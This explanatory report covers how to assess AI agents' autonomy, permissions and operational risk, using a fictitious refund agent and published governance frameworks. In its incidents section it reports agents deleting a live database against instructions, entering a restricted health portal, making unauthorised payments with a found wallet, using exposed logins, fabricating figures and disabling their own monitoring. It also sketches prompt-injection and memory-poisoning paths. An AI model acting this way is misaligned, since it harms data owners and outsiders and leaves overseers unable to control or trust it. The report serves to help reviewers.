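# Assessing autonomy and operational risk in AI agents beyond responsible-AI checklists

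## AI agents, their autonomy and the frameworks used to review them

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools. A chatbot answers a question about a late parcel with text, while an agent can look up the order, change the delivery address, refund the postage and email the customer. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle routine office work.

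Many of these companies already review their AI systems against a responsible-AI framework, which is a set of principles, such as fairness, transparency and safety, with recommended practices. In daily use, they often reduce the framework to a responsible-AI checklist of review questions drawn from the principles. Reviewing an agent also requires finding out what it can do, how much it decides on its own and how much harm a wrong action would cause.

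Each later section applies one step of the assessment to the same fictitious example, a refund agent. The agent handles 2,000 customer emails a day for an online retailer. It can read and write the order database and issue refunds of up to $200.

### How an agent works

There is no agreed definition of an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), but official descriptions overlap a good deal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes systems that interact with an environment, take in information and act on their own in service of a goal. Such a system typically combines a generative model with "scaffolding software", ordinary code that connects the model to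 tools. The agencies write "super intelligence" where older documents use "artificial intelligence". The OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, explains in a footnote that the new phrase covers the same technologies, so it does not indicate how intelligent a given agent is.

IMDA lists the parts of an AI agent. The central part is the model, usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text. Plain-language instructions set out the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools connect the model's output to other systems, for example to query a database, make a payment or call another agent. Access controls limit what the agent can see and change, guardrails check its behaviour before, during or after an action, approval rules make it wait for a person to sign off, and logs record what happened.

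The scaffolding joins the parts in a loop. It sends the model the instructions, the goal and a list of available tools. The model produces a plan, or just the next step, as a request to call one tool with particular inputs. If the permissions allow it, the scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives on the next pass. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished, a limit is reached, or a person stops it.

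Suppose a customer writes to the refund agent that a $60 kettle arrived broken. On the first pass, the model requests the order record, and the database returns one showing a Tuesday delivery and no earlier refund. On the second pass, the model requests a $60 refund, and the payment system returns a confirmation. Two more passes update the record and send a reply. No programmer specified that sequence in advance, and a different email might have led to a request for a photograph or to a refusal.

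IMDA's guidance describes a similar real case. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, runs an agent that handles its internal IT requests. For harder requests, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems, identifies a probable cause and writes up a proposed fix, then waits for an engineer to approve it.

Since each result feeds the next step, an early mistake can affect later steps. In IMDA's example, a supply-chain agent makes up an inventory figure and then orders too much or too little stock because of it. Larger systems give errors more ways to spread because they link several agents, either in sequence, under a supervising agent or as peers that hand work to one another.

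### Action space and autonomy

An agent's action space is easily confused with its autonomy. The action space is everything the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. The agent may work only inside a sealed test environment, or it may reach the company's own systems or outside services, and in each of these it may have permission only to read or also to write. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself what to do, without a person directing or approving each step. It depends on how closely people are involved and on the instructions, which can prescribe a procedure or leave the agent to plan.

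IMDA uses several configurations of a software-engineering agent to show the difference between what an agent can do and how much it decides for itself. In one, the agent can browse the web and read and modify files, but a person approves each step or a fixed procedure dictates it. In another, the agent can search and read any file and decides for itself how to diagnose a fault, but it cannot write to a file or reach an outside system.

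The distinction between action space and autonomy matters because different controls change each one. Removing a tool, or changing a permission from write to read, shrinks the action space. Adding an approval step lowers autonomy without changing the action space. If the approver gets tired and starts accepting everything, then without any change in settings, an agent that can browse and edit files is effectively deciding alone.

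Some action spaces are hard even to list. A computer-use agent works through a screen, mouse and keyboard, so it can take any action a person could take at that computer.

A reviewer can learn little about either property from how advanced the model is. The OCC tells its bank examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By that reasoning, the refund agent deserves attention even if its model is simple, because it can alter records and pay out money. The three facts about it do not show whether it follows a written refund policy or uses judgement, or whether anyone approves a payment first. A reviewer has to establish both before placing it on any of the published autonomy scales.

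### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss under some conditions. For example, it is a hazard if the refund agent can refund the same order twice, even though the company has not lost anything yet. The company loses money when a customer asks for a refund twice, by mistake or on purpose, and the agent pays both times.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. As a made-up example, if the agent handles 2,000 emails a day and one in 500 leads to a wrong refund, it makes four wrong refunds a day, which cost $200 at an average of $50 each. Losses on a bad day could be far higher than this average. The $200 limit applies to each refund, so if every email led to one refund at the limit, a single day would cost $400,000, and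 nothing in the three facts about the agent rules that out.

IMDA lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that affect a risk's impact, and the agent's level of autonomy among those that affect its likelihood. Access to outside systems affects both, because an agent can do damage in those systems and can also pick up hostile text from them.

Operational risk is the chance and size of loss from an agent's actions, or from failures of the people, processes and systems around it, in daily use. The term is common in banking, where the OCC tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category because it can introduce, amplify or modify risks that a bank already manages, including operational, compliance and credit risk. A duplicate refund is the same loss whether a clerk or an agent issues it, but an agent can repeat the error faster and more times before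 somebody notices.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place. In the example, if the payment system refuses any second refund on the same order, and that rule prevents three of the four wrong refunds, the residual risk is about $50 a day. NIST advises organisations to document residual risk because it falls on the people who use the system or are affected by it.

### What the frameworks ask for

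AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business for teams that build AI systems, turns principles into review questions. Its example is an application that writes descriptions of condominiums for sale. For fairness, the team asks whether the text is equally welcoming to each group of buyers. For accuracy, it checks that the condominium's features come from the source data and were not invented by the model, and for privacy, it checks for details about past occupants. AWS arranges such questions in eight focus areas that follow the phases of a machine-learning project, and answers each with a set of best practices. Builders decide which questions apply. AWS also warns them not to use the guidance as a compliance or assurance checklist, which is easy to forget once the questions are in a spreadsheet with boxes to tick.

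Three general frameworks lie behind many company programmes. Two are voluntary and one is law.

NIST's framework, from January 2023, is voluntary and applies to any sector. It has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and responsibilities for all its AI work. For a given system, it describes the setting and the risks that arise there (Map), analyses and tracks those risks (Measure), and ranks and acts on them (Manage). The goal is a trustworthy system, which for NIST has seven characteristics. It works reliably as intended, is safe, resists attacks and recovers from mishaps, is accountable and transparent, is explainable and interpretable, protects privacy, and is fair, with harmful bias kept in check. NIST does not prescribe how much risk to accept, but it advises safely stopping development and deployment when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent.

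NIST is revising the framework's text. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST notes on its site. In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The graphic accompanying the announcement still shows the same four functions.

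ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, focuses on the organisation more than on any one AI system. ISO (2023) describes it as a set of requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs its AI. It uses Plan-Do-Check-Act, a cycle in which managers set up a process, run it, check the results and correct it. Adoption is voluntary, but an organisation must meet the standard's clauses to be certified, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains. One clause requires the organisation to determine its role towards each system, for instance as provider or user. ISO says the standard does not look at the details of specific applications, so a certificate gives a buyer some assurance about how a company manages AI but very little about what its agents are permitted to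 do.

The EU AI Act is binding, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes its four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. It imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as those that sort CVs, score exams or help decide who gets a loan. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, lists risk management, data governance and human oversight among these duties. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and the Act leaves the rest unregulated.

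Most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules apply later. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Legislators postponed both dates partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. The refund agent resembles none of the Commission's high-risk examples. If the company sells in the EU, its main duty is probably to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. That requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, Mills reports, and legislators did not postpone it.

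None of the three frameworks sets a standard for how much an agent may decide alone, according to the Responsible AI Institute's *Are Today’s Governance Frameworks Ready for Agentic AI?*. The institute sells reviews of agent autonomy, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### Fairness, transparency, safety and controllability

The same principles recur across frameworks. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) compared 11 frameworks and found accountability or governance in all of them, fairness in ten, and privacy and human oversight in nine. The paper had to merge differently worded labels to get those counts, so the frameworks agree mainly in vocabulary. Their definitions vary, as comparing NIST's framework with AWS's *Responsible AI* page shows.

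| Principle | NIST | AWS | A question for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Harmful bias is under management | Considering effects on different groups of stakeholders | Do customers who write in poor English get refunds as often as others with the same complaint? |
| Transparency | How far information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it | Enabling people to make informed choices about engaging with a system | Do customers know that software reads and answers their emails? |
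| Safety | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Preventing harmful output and misuse | Could a reply or a database change harm a customer? |
| Controllability | No separate characteristic; the ability to shut down, modify or intervene comes under safety | Having mechanisms to monitor and steer the system's behaviour | Can staff see refunds as they go out, and halt them? |

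A reviewer of the refund agent would look for different problems under the two definitions of safety. AWS's definition focuses on what the system produces, such as an abusive reply. NIST's focuses on states the system might bring about, including danger to property, so a reviewer could reasonably treat an order database full of wrong entries as a safety problem.

Controllability is the principle most relevant to agents, and AWS is unusual in giving it a separate heading. AWS's definition covers monitoring and steering, and NIST's safety advice adds the ability to intervene and to shut a system down. For assessing agents, controllability needs to mean people's ability to monitor, steer, override and stop a system. The refund agent needs a separate arrangement for each of these. Staff monitor it through a live record of refunds and steer it by editing its instructions. To override it, someone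 needs the authority to cancel a payment the agent has requested. To stop it, someone needs to be able to cut off its access to the payment system while emails are still coming in.

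## What responsible-AI checklists catch and miss when a system acts

A company that puts the refund agent through a responsible-AI checklist will probably find something worth fixing, but could still approve an agent that pays some customers twice. Most checklist questions concern how good a decision is or how much people know about it. An agent can make good, transparent decisions and still do damage because of how often it acts or what it has permission to change.

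### The refund agent under four headings

A typical fairness question is whether customers who write in poor English get refunds as often as others with the same complaint. A reviewer might take 800 past emails about goods that arrived broken, half in fluent English and half in poor English. Suppose the agent refunded 320 of the 400 fluent writers (80%) and 240 of the others (60%). The gap of 20 percentage points is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is a serious problem that a reviewer would not have found by reading emails one at a time.

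The same 800 emails could also have led to duplicate refunds that the reviewer would not see. For example, if the payment system is slow to confirm a refund, the scaffolding may report a failure and the model may request the refund again, so the customer gets the money twice. If this happens with 2% of refunds in both groups, about 11 of the 560 refunded customers are paid twice. The refund rates stay at 80% and 60% because they count each refunded customer once. Refunding more customers in the group with the lower rate would correct the unfairness but not this fault, and it would slightly increase the number of duplicates.

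Under transparency, a reviewer asks whether customers know that software answers their emails, and whether the company can explain a refusal. The review may well find replies signed "Anna" with no notice that Anna is a program, or refusals that give no reason. But an explanation can be clear and match the records while the records are wrong. Suppose a customer reports two broken mugs from one order, and the agent refunds one mug but marks the whole order as refunded. When the customer writes again about the other mug, the agent checks the record and refuses, explaining that the order has already been refunded. A reviewer who compares the explanation with the record will see that they match, and would have to go back to the customer's first email to find the error.

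Such mistakes tend to grow. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), has studied agents that respond to IT faults, where each attempted repair can make the original problem worse. In the mug example, the false entry could also reach the stock count and the monthly accounts, where no customer would complain about it.

The usual safety question is whether a reply could harm someone. Testing for this is worthwhile because it can catch dangerous replies. For example, a reviewer might send the agent a complaint about a sparking kettle and find that it suggests plugging the kettle in again to check. But a thousand harmless replies would be no evidence about the agent's permissions. The agent needs only to mark orders as refunded, yet it can write to the whole order database, which presumably includes prices and delivery addresses. This extra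 access may cause no trouble for months. Then somebody sends an email containing text meant to make the agent follow the sender's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and the agent changes the address on another customer's parcel. The same email could do much less harm if the agent could write only to the refund field.

To assess controllability, a reviewer checks whether staff can see refunds as they go out and halt them. The reviewer may find that the only way to stop the agent is to shut down the company's entire email system, which nobody would do over a few odd refunds. Once the company adds a proper stop button, the system meets this requirement, even if staff look at the screen only once an hour. If the 2,000 emails arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, the agent handles 250 between looks. At the $200 limit, it could refund as much as $50,000 before anyone has a reason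 to press the button.

Companies have long had controls for these operational failures. An auditor examining a refund desk staffed by clerks would look for duplicate payments, clerks with more system access than their work requires, and entries that do not match the goods. But when the system contains a model, a project team may treat the responsible-AI review as the whole review, and the people who know about payment controls might never see the system.

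### How far the frameworks cover agents

Checklists take their headings from published frameworks, so a gap in the frameworks can easily become a gap in the checklist. Two comparisons of frameworks are relevant here, and at first they seem to disagree.

Satta Chiris and Mishra's findings are more reassuring. All 11 frameworks they examined include accountability, ten include transparency, ten include fairness, and nine include human oversight. They take this overlap as a sign of growing international consensus about what an assessment has to measure.

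Of these principles, human oversight matters most for agents, but the paper's count of frameworks that include it is the least reliable. The paper's table of framework contents lists "Human Oversight/Autonomy" for only two entries, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Three other entries have something similar, such as "lifecycle oversight" for ISO/IEC 42001. The fairness count also looks too high by at least one, since the table lists no fairness item for ISO/IEC 42001 or for the Cooperative AI Foundation's framework on multi-agent risks. It is safest to conclude that most frameworks touch on most of these principles somewhere.

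No entry in the table mentions reversibility or an agent's permissions. Satta Chiris and Mishra add reversibility themselves when they score a web agent that fills in sign-up forms.

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, looked for agent risks by name and found far fewer matches. They work at Eticas, a company that audits AI systems. Their taxonomy sorts AI risks into categories, and for each category they searched 18 outside frameworks for a counterpart. The Agentic AI category covers risks from systems that plan for themselves, call tools, carry out chains of actions and interact with other agents. Counting the best match that each framework offers for a category gives these totals:

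| Eticas category | Frameworks with a close or exact match | Weaker match only | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Transparency and explainability | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

Three of the five close matches for agents come from documents written specifically about agents: a profile from the Cloud Security Alliance, a list of the top ten security risks for agentic applications from the security foundation OWASP, and AIUC-1. The other two come from IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks drawn from regulations and company policies. Among the general frameworks behind many company programmes, the EU AI Act and NIST's framework have only weaker matches, and ISO/IEC 42001 has none. A company that builds its checklist from those three will find few of an agent's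 risks named in them.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the gap to timing. Regulators and standards bodies take years to agree on a text, while companies adopted agents within roughly eighteen months. Timing explains much of the gap, but not all of it. AIR 2024 came out before most of the agent-specific documents and still has a close match, while China's TC260 framework has no close match even though its second version dates from September 2025.

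Some of the gap also comes from how Eticas counts. The company's auditors did the matching by hand, call it tentative, and prefer to record a gap when the only available match is weak. They also file several attacks on agents, including tool misuse and memory poisoning, under "Security and misuse", where coverage is broad. Eticas sells audits, so it benefits if buyers believe the public frameworks are incomplete.

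The two comparisons conflict much less once their different counting rules are taken into account. Satta Chiris and Mishra give a framework credit for related wording, while Eticas requires a recognisable counterpart. Both results are compatible with a field in which general commitments to human oversight are common but specific guidance about what an agent may do is rare.

### Four incidents

Documented incidents give a more practical test, but hindsight makes it too easy to write the right question once a failure is public, so it helps to use a list written for general use. Saxena's *Agentic AI Readiness Checklist for Enterprise Teams*, from the Responsible AI Institute, sets out questions for companies about to let an agent work alone. Its eight headings run from the system's purpose to incident response, and it is about as operational as published checklists get.

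In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to a user, the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Satta Chiris and Mishra cite the deletion as an example of catastrophic loss to an organisation. Fairness questions have no bearing on this failure. A reviewer asking the usual controllability question, whether the user can steer the agent, could have answered yes because Lemkin gave it a plain instruction, but that instruction was the only thing protecting the data. Asking which actions require approval, as Saxena does, would have exposed the weakness, since deleting live data evidently required none.

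Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, afterwards promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically. This separation changes the agent's action space and works whether or not the model follows its instructions. IMDA gives deleting a database as its example of a critical step where an otherwise independent agent waits for a person.

The second incident harmed an organisation that had no part in the project. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model working on a health research task entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal in Australia (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). It reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The company told the government agency Services Australia on 10 September, twelve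 weeks after the event (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays within the government.

A privacy reviewer would have asked whether the task involved personal data, and "no, only statistics" would have been a reasonable answer. Saxena's question about what data the system can access comes closer, but the result depends on how the reviewer answers it. A list of the sources the team meant the model to use would not have included a restricted portal, though testing what the model could reach might have shown that the list was too short. Saxena also asks how a company identifies incidents, and twelve weeks of silence suggests that OpenAI had no good answer in June. Her list contains nothing about outsiders whose systems the agent might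 enter, or about who would warn them.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a third case. During testing on 26 June 2026, a model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment to complete its task. Its written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission, and then described the money as "effectively abandoned".

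Any kind of checklist, including Saxena's, would have trouble catching this case. A reviewer who asked whether the agent could spend money would have looked through its tools, found no wallet, and written "no". But the agent could do more than its tool list showed, because it could also use what it came across. Good records did not help much either. The model's reasoning was available to read, which would satisfy a question about whether the company logs actions for review, but OpenAI did not discover the payment until September. A better question for the refund agent would be whether the company's systems hold passwords or payment keys that the agent could find and use. A reviewer would need to search for them to answer it.

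An ordinary responsible-AI question would have caught part of the fourth incident. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that a model given a routine question about earnings in a California county used exposed login details without authorisation, failed to find the figures, and then invented them. Checking figures against their source is standard advice, much like AWS's check that a condominium's advertised features come from the source data. A reviewer who did that would have caught the invented numbers. The unauthorised login was arguably worse, but the reviewer would have missed it because a wrong number doesn't show which systems the agent entered to look for the right one.

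OpenAI has also reported that agents weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). So a reviewer who reads that monitoring is in place still has to check that it works.

These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, and its disclosure framework is voluntary, so the company decides what to include. The wallet payment took place in a test, and the model that entered the Medicare portal was a research model. The refund agent has a narrow job and only a handful of tools, so it can reach fewer systems. Like the larger systems, though, it can have openings that nobody intended. TechTarget notes that in several of the incidents companies disclosed during the summer of 2026, the model exploited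 such an opening, such as an internet connection or a configuration error. The documents a team gives a reviewer describe the intended set-up, so they would not include these openings.

### What binds an agent in December 2026

As of December 2026, the law only partly makes up for the voluntary frameworks' thin coverage of agents.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but they are within its scope. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", and an agent built on a language model fits that description. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, write that the Act's scope fails to consider agentic AI because the Act appeared before such systems were common. That is a fair comment on the Act's guidance, but it does not mean that agents are exempt.

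Under the Act, the duties of an agent's owner depend mainly on what the agent is used for. An agent that sorts CVs counts as high-risk, but the high-risk rules, which require the company to put a person in charge of it, do not apply until December 2027. The refund agent's owner probably has little to do beyond telling customers that software is replying, whether the agent pays refunds on its own or waits for a clerk to approve each one. The Responsible AI Institute criticizes the Act more generally for dealing with use cases and assuming that a system will keep working in known, fixed ways.

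Even the high-risk rules will leave the company a lot to work out. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the rules require "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without specifying how to measure them. European standards bodies are writing technical specifications, but these will mostly cover how to demonstrate compliance.

Article 55 of the Act also places a duty, already in force, on firms that develop the largest models, classed as general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Fortune (2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about agents that had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The retailer that runs the refund agent is not such a provider, so it would not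 have to report under Article 55 if the agent went wrong.

Guidance for American banks on managing model risk deals mainly with the possibility that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The current version is the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, which, according to Liu and colleagues, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. They write the same of SR 11-7, which is odd because that guidance dates from 2011, before such systems existed. The claim about SR 26-2 is at least plausible given its date. If it is correct, a bank cannot cite compliance with SR 26-2 as evidence that it has its agents under control.

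Bank examiners can still ask about an agent that SR 26-2 does not cover, because the OCC has them treat AI as part of the risks a bank already manages. The refund agent belongs to a retailer, so neither document applies to it. Data-protection and consumer law still apply to what the agent does with people's details and money, as they would to a clerk. The company must rely largely on voluntary frameworks and its own judgement to decide how to assess the agent.

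### Gaps in the frameworks and shallow use of them

Defenders of the existing frameworks have a good case. IMDA, which has written more detailed guidance on agents than most regulators, holds that principles such as transparency, accountability and fairness still apply but need translating into practice. In its view the risks are familiar, because an agent inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software and of language models. These risks can cause trouble in new ways through the agent's components, as when a made-up stock figure leads to a wrong order.

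The general frameworks also require more than the checklists that companies derive from them. NIST's Map function, applied properly to the refund agent, would cover the payment system and the order database. NIST also calls for mechanisms to override or switch off a system that departs from its intended use, and for people to be responsible for those mechanisms. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess and treat AI risks through systematic impact assessment. A team that followed either document carefully would have good reason to ask what happens when a payment confirmation arrives late.

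A failure counts against the people using the framework if a careful reader of the full text would have had to examine the problem, and against the framework if not. By that standard, the duplicate refunds, the unneeded database permissions and the false entry about the mugs are mostly the users' fault. NIST calls for a system to work reliably as intended, which includes keeping correct records, and to resist attacks, and the refund agent does neither.

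A company can use a checklist shallowly by accepting weak evidence as well as by asking superficial questions. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published test results for GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023. Testers placed email addresses in the text the model was working from. The model disclosed them 0% of the time when that text contained no prior example of a disclosure, 51% with one example and 84% with three. Seven frameworks list this kind of leak as a risk, so a gap in the frameworks would not explain missing it. A company that ran only the test with no examples could have ticked the privacy box in good faith. The model is old and the exact figures no longer matter much, but a ticked box could represent any of the three results.

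Galdon Clavell and colleagues also believe, based on audits of more than fifty AI systems, that weak governance is the main reason such systems fail in practice. They say systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check for unfairness before launch, but they publish no figures to support this. If they are right, a mandatory checklist is worth having even with mediocre questions, because it makes at least one person check the system.

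The frameworks deserve only limited credit, though. Almost any failure can be placed under "works reliably as intended" once it has happened, but a heading that broad is little help to a reviewer who does not already know where to look, and people use checklists because they are unsure what to look for. The case for the frameworks is strongest for a team with experience of agents, which would probably have found the duplicate refunds anyway.

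Even a careful reading of the frameworks leaves some gaps. The Responsible AI Institute finds no clear approach to delegation, in addition to the missing standard for autonomy. Suppose the refund agent starts passing damaged-parcel cases to a courier's claims agent, which then submits a false claim. Under the frameworks, the retailer should have accountable people, but there is no guidance on how to divide responsibility between the two companies. Another gap is drift, where a system gradually comes to act more freely than it did when the company approved it. These gaps are consistent with Eticas finding few matches.

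Better checklists can cover some operational risks. Saxena's questions include what the agent can start on its own, whether anyone has tested the shutdown mechanism, who reviews permissions, and which changes trigger a new round of testing. She gives the example of an unnamed financial institution that let its agent retrieve and summarise information but not approve transactions, and that reviewed the agent's data access every quarter. The institution reported that reviews were shorter and that it was better prepared for audits. Saxena gives no figures or comparison with the institution's earlier practice, so the example shows that a company can use such a list, but not whether the list prevents losses.

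Good answers to all of Saxena's questions would still leave some of the refund agent's problems unsolved. She doesn't ask whether staff can undo an action, how much the agent can pay out in total before something stops it, or what happens when it repeats a step that has already succeeded. The $200 limit would pass as a sensible boundary under her first heading, but it doesn't cap the day's total or the number of refunds on one order.

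## Recording what an agent can do and how much it decides alone

A reviewer needs a list of everything an agent can do, and the limit on each action, before rating its autonomy or scoring its risk. For the refund agent, this list makes the missing daily cap on refunds easy to spot.

### The inventory

For each tool, the reviewer records whether the agent can write or only read, which account the tool runs under, what data it reaches and any limit on amounts. The inventory also covers outside parties, anything the agent keeps between conversations, and other agents that send it work or take work from it. If a vendor supplies the agent, the reviewer notes that, since IMDA advises companies to consider how much this limits their visibility into the agent and their control over it.

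Few teams have all this in one place. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, argue that current practice buries decisions about delegation in prompts, tool descriptions and runtime policies. They want teams to write these decisions into an Agentic Delegation Policy, which sets out the agent's authority in tiers. In a companion document, the Agency Justification Record, the team explains why the job needs an agent rather than something simpler. The refund agent's owner might struggle to justify using an agent for some of its work, since an ordinary program could refund every parcel that the courier has marked as lost.

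The account behind each tool is easy to overlook. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires every agent to have an identity and no more authority than whoever delegated the work to it. Suppose the retailer's clerks may refund up to $100 and the agent may refund up to $200. If a clerk can tell the agent to refund $180, the clerk has gained a power that the company never granted. Shared accounts cause a different problem. If the agent and the company's website use the same login for the order database, nobody can tell from the log which of them changed a price.

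Here is how the refund agent's inventory might look, with invented details for the accounts and the memory:

| Entry | What the agent may do | Account | Data and people it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support mailbox | Read every message and send replies | Shared support login | Anyone who knows the address |
| Order database | Read and write every field | Same login as the website | Names, addresses, prices, past orders |
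| Payment system | Refund up to $200 at a time, with no daily cap | The agent's own key | Customers, through an outside payment company |
| Memory | No separate store, but it can leave notes on an order and read them later | Same login as the website | Summaries of customers' emails |
| Other agents | None so far | None | None |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* requires every agent loop to have a budget, which limits what the loop may use up, and a breaker, which stops the loop at that limit. The payment row shows that the refund agent has a limit on each payment but no budget or breaker.

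The memory row belongs in the record even though the team never built a memory, because the notes carry what one customer wrote into later conversations. IMDA counts this kind of persistence as raising the risk when the data is sensitive.

An inventory also needs an owner. IMDA describes "agent sprawl", where a company keeps creating agents without central management, and old and new ones may not work well together. The last row of the table stays accurate only if anyone who connects a second agent has to report it.

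### Following untrusted text

Taint tracing shows which actions in the agent's inventory an outsider could cause. A reviewer follows untrusted text from the point where it enters the system to every action it can influence. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency covers the method in its voluntary guidance on securing agents. Baker McKenzie (2026) dates the final version to 17 June 2026. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, the agency presents taint tracing as a complement to threat modelling, in which reviewers work out how an attacker might compromise the system.

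The name comes from software security, where programmers mark outside input as tainted and follow every variable that depends on it. For agents, the security vendor Geordie AI counts any untrusted input as a taint source, including web pages, customer records and users' messages.

For the refund agent, the trace begins at the mailbox, since anyone can send an email. The scaffolding puts the email into the model's input. From then on, the reviewer has to treat everything the model produces as tainted, because nobody can reliably show that a particular sentence in the input had no effect on the output, as a programmer often can for variables in an ordinary program. The taint therefore reaches the refund request, the database update and the reply.

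Untrusted text can also end up in the order notes. Suppose a customer writes, "Your manager has agreed to refund $200 if anything else goes wrong", and the agent summarises this in a note. When the customer complains again a month later, the agent reads the note, which now looks like the company's own record of a promise. The reviewer therefore has to mark the database as a new source of untrusted text as well as a place where such text ends up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also requires memory and messages to carry their provenance, a record of where they came from. If the note is labelled as a customer's claim, the agent is less likely to mistake it for a manager's decision.

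By the end of the trace, almost everything the refund agent does is tainted. That is correct for an agent that reads strangers' emails, but the retailer doesn't yet know what to fix. To find out, the reviewer looks along each path for a check that the emails cannot influence. The payment system enforces the $200 limit in its own code, so no email can raise it. Nothing similar protects the delivery address, and the simplest remedy is to remove the agent's permission to change it. The trace shows only possible paths, so the reviewer still has to judge how likely each one is.

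### Five roles for the user

Reviewers mostly record autonomy on scales of levels. Liu and colleagues trace these to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cite the SAE levels of driving automation as proof that regulators and industry can build on such a scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of agent autonomy by the role left to the user.

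| Level | User's role | Who does what | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | A clerk handles the email and has the agent find the order |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time | A clerk and the agent share the inbox, and the clerk can finish any case the agent has started |
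| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks a clerk how generous to be with a long-standing customer, then continues |
| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off | The agent prepares a $150 refund and waits for a yes |
| L5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch | The agent pays and replies without asking anyone |

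The consultant and approver roles are the hardest to tell apart. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent writing a research report. The agent asks a consultant what the report should look like, whereas it picks a format itself and asks an approver only to confirm it.

They use the same model, tools and request at all five levels because they mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent can consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple job. If they are right, buying a better model does not commit the retailer to a higher level. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply only to the tools and environment the body had examined, so connecting a new database tool could invalidate it.

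Feng and colleagues define the user in their scale as whoever makes the initial request. This works for a personal assistant, where the same person asks for the work and supervises it. With the refund agent, however, the user would be the customer, and letting customers approve their own refunds is no safeguard. To apply the scale to a customer-service agent, the reviewer has to treat the clerk as the user. IMDA's version, which condenses the scale to four steps, avoids this problem by referring to "the human".

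A level also means little without the name of its scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets several scales side by side, including one by Morris and colleagues that names the role of the AI instead of the user's. Level 2 on that scale is "AI as a consultant", which takes on substantial work but only when a person calls on it. On Feng's scale, the consultant is a person at level 3 who advises an agent that leads. A vendor who describes a product as "level 3, consultant" and a buyer who has read the Morris scale could easily misunderstand each other.

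### Separate dimensions and code inspection

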